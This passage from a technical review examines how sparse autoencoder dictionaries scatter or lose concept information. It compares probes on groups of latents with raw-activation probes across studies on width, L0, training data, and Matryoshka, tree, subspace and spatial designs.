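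No single latent passed the study's checks for large directional errors, but this alone doesn't establish that the dictionary lost the information. Every latent would fail if the dictionary had dropped the information, but every latent could also fail if fifty of them each carried a little of it. In the second case, a probe on the full code could still match the raw probe. The study reports no full-code probe for directional error, so its results don't distinguish between the two cases.

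The checks were also strict, requiring a latent to keep its predictive power among events with similar brightness and pulse counts. Brightness is a good predictor of how reliable the estimate will be, so a latent that tracks brightness would fail this check but still be useful in a group. Chance in training also affected which latents passed. Across four dictionaries trained from different random starts, a latent for events dominated by noise-prone pulses passed every check in only one, although each dictionary had more than 100 latents that followed the same general trend.

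Another experiment found that the dictionary contained at least some of the information about directional error, spread over many latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* describes a small network that predicts this error from the same activation. When the team set to zero a family of 194 latents that become less active as noise-prone pulses take over, the predicted error rose by 0.78 on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the whole activation with its mean changed the prediction by 0.85 on average.

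The main comparison has no full-code probes, but an appendix to the paper includes them for properties that describe the shape of an event. The scores below, for four of these properties, are R² values, the share of a property's variance that a linear model predicts on held-out events. The dictionary has 1,024 latents.

| Property of the event | Raw activation | All latents | Best single latent | Latents needed for 90% of the full-code score |
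|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 32 |
| Straightness | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 128 |
| Vertical spread | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 256 |
| Concentration of charge | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 256 |

For the first three properties, the full code does as well as the raw activation, so single latents score low because the information is split across many latents. Vertical spread is an extreme case. A single latent predicts 10% of its variance, and reaching 90% of the full-code score takes a quarter of the dictionary. The researchers used a shortcut to select the latents, so a better search might find smaller sets.

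For concentration of charge, by contrast, the score falls by 0.09 between the raw activation and the full code, then by another 0.46 between the full code and the best single latent. Information lost by the dictionary therefore accounts for about a sixth of the total gap, and fragmentation for the rest. The dictionary explained 99.4% of the variance in the activations, so even a very small reconstruction error can include a noticeable loss of information about a concept.

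In a dictionary for an earlier layer, the score for concentration of charge fell by the same 0.09, from 0.73 to 0.64, but 64 latents were enough to reach 90% of the full-code score. So the choice of layer can change how many latents a property is spread across without changing how much information about it is lost.

In the part-of-speech experiment by Bondielli and colleagues, by contrast, most of the drop came between the raw activation and the full code. The two results are not directly comparable, because their set of 498 latents leaves little room for fragmentation to show, whereas the neutrino table starts from a single latent. The language dictionary may also preserve less of the activation. Shi and colleagues list dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance, compared with 99.4% in the neutrino model, which has only 256 coordinates to rebuild. Loss may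 well account for more of the gap in language models than in the neutrino model.

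## Whether better dictionaries close the gap

A dictionary may lose a concept, or spread it over many latents, because of its training. If so, a wider dictionary, more suitable training text or a better design should bring a group of latents closer to the raw probe. If sparse coding itself is the cause, part of the gap will remain even in the best dictionary. Researchers have tried all three remedies, but most studies measured single latents or absorption, and only some trained a raw probe on the same data.

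### Width and L0

Kantamneni and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths and sparsities on their probing tasks. Width made almost no difference to the probes on latents. A higher L0 helped, but not enough to change the outcome of the benchmark. These results are direct evidence about the gap, because the probes combine a group of latents and the baselines on raw activations ran on the same tasks.

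A wider dictionary has room for more features, but it also tends to divide each concept more finely, so a fixed number of latents covers less of it. These two effects may cancel out. If the division continued without limit, general concepts such as "starts with A" would never get a latent of their own in a large dictionary. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that the division has a limit and that general latents lost in medium-sized dictionaries return in larger ones.

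They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK dictionaries on about 90 million texts, with widths from 512 to 131,072 latents. The number of latents allowed to fire rose from 32 in the narrowest dictionary to 128 in the widest. They looked for latents that match categories in three hierarchies: the first letter and first two letters of English words, the continent and country of cities, and six ranks of living organisms from kingdom to genus. For each category, they used half of the data to choose the best single latent and its threshold, and the other half to measure F1. Average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of every hierarchy.

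For some first letters, F1 fell as the dictionary grew, then recovered. The table covers the letter A in dictionaries for one of the models. Each number is the share of words with a given beginning on which the latent fires.

| Width | What the latent mainly represents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | The letter A | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | The letter A | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
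| 2,048 | "ab" | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 2,048 | "as" | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 131,072 | The letter A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Peng and colleagues explain the curve with an example about pets. Suppose the model has one feature for pets, one for dogs and one for cats, and every text about pets is about either dogs or cats. If the dictionary has only one latent for these features, the best direction is mostly "pet", and the latent fires on all the pet texts. If it has two, the best choice is one latent for "pet plus dog" and another for "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on both kinds of text. With three, it can represent each feature separately, and one latent again fires on all the pet texts.

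The number of latents that can fire at once also matters. Representing a dog with separate "pet" and "dog" latents takes two active latents, while a combined latent takes only one, so another can represent something else in the text. A large dictionary may therefore still combine features if too few latents can be active at once. When the team let 128 latents fire at every width, the dip disappeared, and they suggest that splitting may mainly result from setting L0 too low.

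This makes the recovery at large widths harder to interpret. In the original series, the widest dictionaries also had the highest L0, so either change could have brought back the general latents. The series with a fixed L0 shows that a higher L0 can remove the dip, but it skips the width of 2,048 used in the table. The missing test is a very wide dictionary with only 32 active latents. If its latent for the letter A still had holes, width alone would not be the remedy. That result would agree with the sweep by Kantamneni's team and with *SAEBench*, where absorption increased with width and decreased as L0 rose.

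A higher L0 also made directions less consistent across dictionary sizes. With 128 active latents instead of 32, the share of directions in a 4,096-latent dictionary that reappeared in every larger dictionary fell from 73% to 59% for one embedding model and from 69% to 64% for the other.

The curve describes single latents, and the curve for a group would probably dip much less. At a width of 2,048, the latent for the letter A fires on only 24% of words that start with "ab", but the latent for "ab" fires on 87% of them. An OR rule over the four latents in the table would have a recall of at least 0.78 on each of the four beginnings. Covering the whole letter would take about twenty latents, one for each two-letter beginning in the test. The team did not score such groups, and the recalls do not show how precise a group would be.

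They also compared dictionaries only with one another, not with a linear probe on the embeddings, so the curve doesn't show how much of the gap remains at its high end. In the city test, for example, no dictionary of any width reliably detected a city's continent until the team embedded the question "what continent is [city] in" instead of the city's name alone. A linear probe on the embeddings of the names alone would have shown whether the dictionaries had missed the continent or the model had not made it linearly readable.

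### What the theory guarantees

The team also prove a theorem about which features a dictionary recovers. They assume that every embedding is an exact sum of a limited number of features, that the dictionary allows the right number of latents to fire, and that its reconstruction error is close to the lowest possible. Let p_i be the share of texts that contain feature i, and T(m) the sum of these shares for all features less common than the m most common ones. A dictionary of width m then recovers every feature for which

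p_i ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m. Widening the dictionary lowers T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer features. It extends slowly, though. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows with the square root of the width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is sure to recover only ten times as many. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees. For a rare concept such as harmful intent, the theorem gives little assurance at any practical size.

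A second theorem covers features that imply one another, the condition that produces absorption. Its result depends largely on the assumption that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. Suppose the general feature has strength 0.5 and the specific one has strength 1. A latent that has absorbed the general feature fires at 1 and adds the general direction at strength 1, which is 0.5 too much. The general latent can't subtract the excess because its value can't be negative, so absorption causes a reconstruction error. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, both features always had a strength of 1, and absorption caused no error. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out absorption if a real model's general features are always at least as strong as the specific ones, because a dictionary can then absorb them without losing any accuracy.

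### Training text

Of all the remedies, fine-tuning the dictionary on chat data has the clearest measured effect on detection. In the harmful-intent study, it closed about half the gap to the raw probe without any change to the dictionary's design, so that half of the gap was not caused by a limit of sparse coding.

Fine-tuning on conversations might help because it makes features of requests more common in the dictionary's training text, and under the recovery theorem a dictionary represents common features first. This is probably not the whole explanation, since adding the probe's own training prompts brought no significant further gain. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of training text more generally, using dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on separate collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and from other sources. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one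 dictionary had a close match in another. Latents that fired often in both collections were the most likely to match.

Some of the mismatch comes from chance in training rather than from the text. When the team retrained dictionaries on the same data and changed only the random seed, 87% of directions matched at a width of 4,096 but only 55% at 32,768. A developer who compares two dictionaries on one concept, especially wide ones, may therefore be measuring the effect of the seed as well as the quality of the text.

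### Keeping the general latent active

Some designs target absorption directly. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first and smallest group of latents has to reconstruct the activation on its own. Take the toy model again, with a general feature g and a specific feature s at right angles, each of strength 1, and suppose the first group contains the general latent but not the specific one. When both features are present, the activation is g + s. If the general latent fires, the first group reconstructs g and its squared error is 1. If the general latent doesn't fire, the group reconstructs nothing and the error is 2. In an ordinary SAE, the general latent could stay off without increasing the error because the specific latent supplied the missing g. Here, staying off raises the loss, so training favors keeping the general latent active. This protection depends on which group each latent ends up in,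 since a specific latent in the same group could still absorb the general one.

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the relation between general and specific latents into the dictionary. Each latent outside the first level has a parent, and it can fire only if the parent does:

f*_i = f_i if f*_parent(i) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Each level, together with the levels above it, must also reconstruct the activation, as in a Matryoshka SAE. During training, an algorithm moves latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs have large reconstruction errors. The gate prevents a latent for "short" from firing when its parent, which represents the letter S, is inactive. This pair therefore can't show absorption, in which the latent for "short" fires and the parent fails to.

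The gate works only for pairs that training has put together. On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, tree dictionaries had about the same absorption and splitting as Matryoshka ones, and both did better than TopK. The tree design did better than Matryoshka in smaller dictionaries and rebuilt the activations more accurately, but it left more latents permanently inactive. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst absorption and splitting of the four, much as it did on artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*.

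Less absorption doesn't guarantee a better detector, because a latent that fires on every case of its concept may also fire elsewhere. In one tree dictionary, Cao and colleagues examined a latent that responds to words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". It also fired weakly wherever another latent fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". An OR rule with a threshold of zero would wrongly flag each of those cases as a mention of time. The gate may encourage such errors, because child latents can fire only when their parent does, even if only weakly. A higher threshold would remove these false detections, but it would also miss any true cases on which the parent fires weakly.

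Cao and colleagues report results on absorption, splitting, reconstruction and how well people can interpret the latents, but they do not compare a group of latents with a probe on raw activations. The closest comparison for Matryoshka dictionaries uses artificial data, on which their single latents still scored below linear probes.

### Giving a concept several dimensions

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to an argument that the fault lies in sparse coding itself. A latent adds one fixed direction to the reconstruction. If a concept occupies several dimensions, as the days of the week may do, a dictionary that lets only a few latents fire for that concept needs many directions to cover it. Let d be the number of dimensions, k the number of latents that may fire for the concept, t the length of the concept's part of the activation, and ε the largest error allowed. When k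 is smaller than d and the concept fills enough of its space, the required number of directions N satisfies

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

For a circle represented by one latent at a time, d is 2 and k is 1, so halving the error doubles the minimum number of latents. For a four-dimensional concept, still with one latent at a time, halving the error multiplies that minimum by eight. Better training can't avoid this increase, but a higher L0 can, because once k reaches d, the dictionary needs only d directions to reconstruct the concept exactly.

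The usual sparsity penalty, which is on total activity, favours splitting even then. Suppose two perpendicular latents span the circle's plane. Rebuilding a point halfway between them, at distance 1 from the centre, takes a value of about 0.71 from each latent, for a total activity of 1.41. A third latent aimed directly at that point would need a value of only 1. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that any such extra direction lowers the penalised loss when the values are chosen optimally for each input. The proof does not cover TopK dictionaries, which have no such penalty.

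This argument is about how many latents a concept needs. A large enough group need not miss cases, as the earlier example of seven latents for the days of the week showed.

The proposed remedy applies sparsity to groups of latents rather than to individual latents. The version for GPT-2 Small has 4,096 groups of six latents. For each activation, it keeps the 20 groups with the largest overall values. All six latents in a chosen group may take any value, positive or negative, but a further penalty discourages the group from using more dimensions than necessary. The comparison dictionaries also had 24,576 decoder directions in total and a target of 120 active values.

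| Test on GPT-2 Small, layer 7 | Groups of six | Best ordinary dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| First letters on which all the main latents fall silent and another takes over | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption for ten families, such as months and colours | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Correct identification of the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Language-modelling performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7% | 99.7% |

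For the third test, the researchers selected the units that best detected a family, such as weekday names, and trained a classifier on them to identify which weekday was present. The new design used one group of six latents and did better than ordinary dictionaries that could use up to six latents, which is a fair match in size. But the classifier distinguished weekdays from one another, while a detector has to distinguish them from all other words. The reported results also compare dictionaries only with each other, so they don't show how close either kind comes to a probe trained on the raw activations.

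The absorption results for families are more mixed. The test counts the combined contribution of a group of six latents as that of one unit, but scores ordinary latents individually. When the researchers reduced the groups from six latents to two, average family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, nearly the level of the best ordinary dictionary. Much of the advantage therefore depends on group size. On first letters, where the test scored individual latents in every design, the same change raised average absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%, so the design seems to reduce first-letter absorption for some other reason.

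The same comparison is also evidence against a fixed ranking of designs. Matryoshka was the best ordinary dictionary for the ten families, but BatchTopK was the best on first letters. Matryoshka dictionaries had done well on first letters in the tests by Cao and colleagues, which used the same language model and a similar width. But the two studies used different layers, and the subspace study let more latents fire.

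### Fragmented objects in images

An SAE for an image model treats each patch separately. The training loss sums the reconstruction errors and penalties of all the patches, so shuffling the patches together with their latent values doesn't change the total. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* argues that this amounts to assuming that the concepts in one patch are independent of those in the next. But real objects extend over many patches. If a latent for grass fires only on scattered pieces of a lawn, the loss is no higher than if it fired on the whole lawn, as long as other latents explain the remaining pieces equally well.

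The researchers first checked that the activations of the image model DINOv2 break this assumption. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image did. They then divided each patch's latents into a smooth part s, for content shared with the surroundings, and a local part for edges and small objects. For each pair of neighbouring patches i and j, the training loss includes a term proportional to

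‖s_i − s_j‖²

which is large when neighbours have different smooth latents. The encoder estimates the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and the local part from whatever that estimate leaves unexplained.

To measure the effect on detection, the study compares single latents with linear probes on the same activations. The images come from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every pixel has a label such as "ceiling" or "car". With C as the set of classes that the probe detects with an F1 above 0.6, the score is

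normalised F1 = (100/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} F1(best latent for c) / F1(probe for c)

A score of 100 would mean that single latents match the probe on average. The table gives the scores for two types of SAE, each with and without the spatial terms.

| L0 | TopK | TopK, spatial | ReLU | ReLU, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 51.5 | 55.7 |
| 16 | 57.5 | 65.4 | 50.5 | 55.5 |
| 32 | 56.1 | 63.0 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
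| 64 | 52.6 | 61.0 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| 128 | 48.3 | 58.9 | 37.0 | 44.8 |
| 256 | 48.0 | 57.3 | 27.8 | 45.4 |

The spatial version did better at every L0. At an L0 of 16, it reduced a TopK latent's average shortfall from 42.5% to 34.6% of the probe's score, closing about a fifth of the gap. But its reconstructions explained 52% of the variance, down from 70%. With a stronger spatial penalty, one version scored 71.0 but explained only 35% of the variance.

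Part of the improvement might come from extra input, since the spatial encoder reads neighbouring patches and the probe reads only one. Pooled latents had a similar advantage over last-token probes in the studies of language models. But the extra input seems to matter less here than training with the spatial penalty. When the encoder read only the patch itself, adding the penalty raised the score by a median of 6.5 points. Letting the encoder read the neighbours added about two more points.

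The scoring favours the latents in two ways. The study counts a latent's false detections only in images that contain the class, so a latent for ceilings is not penalised for firing on a photograph of a beach. It also picks the best of 3,072 latents using the same score it reports. The true shortfall is therefore probably larger than the table shows, although both problems affect the spatial and ordinary dictionaries.

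The ordinary dictionaries' scores fall as L0 rises, which seems to contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that a higher L0 helped. The difference in read-out may explain this. This study counts a latent as detecting the class whenever its value is above zero, and raising L0 makes latents fire on more patches where the class is absent. A trained probe can give such weak activations little weight while benefiting from the additional active latents. The best dictionary for a plain OR rule may therefore be sparser than the best one for a k-latent probe, and a study that tunes L0 for one read-out may put the other at a disadvantage.

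The spatial study scores only one latent per class. If several latents in an ordinary dictionary each cover part of a lawn, an OR rule over them might recover most of it without changing the training. Comparing that group with the best spatial latent and with the probe would show whether the new design captures information that ordinary latents miss or mainly combines in one latent what was spread across several.
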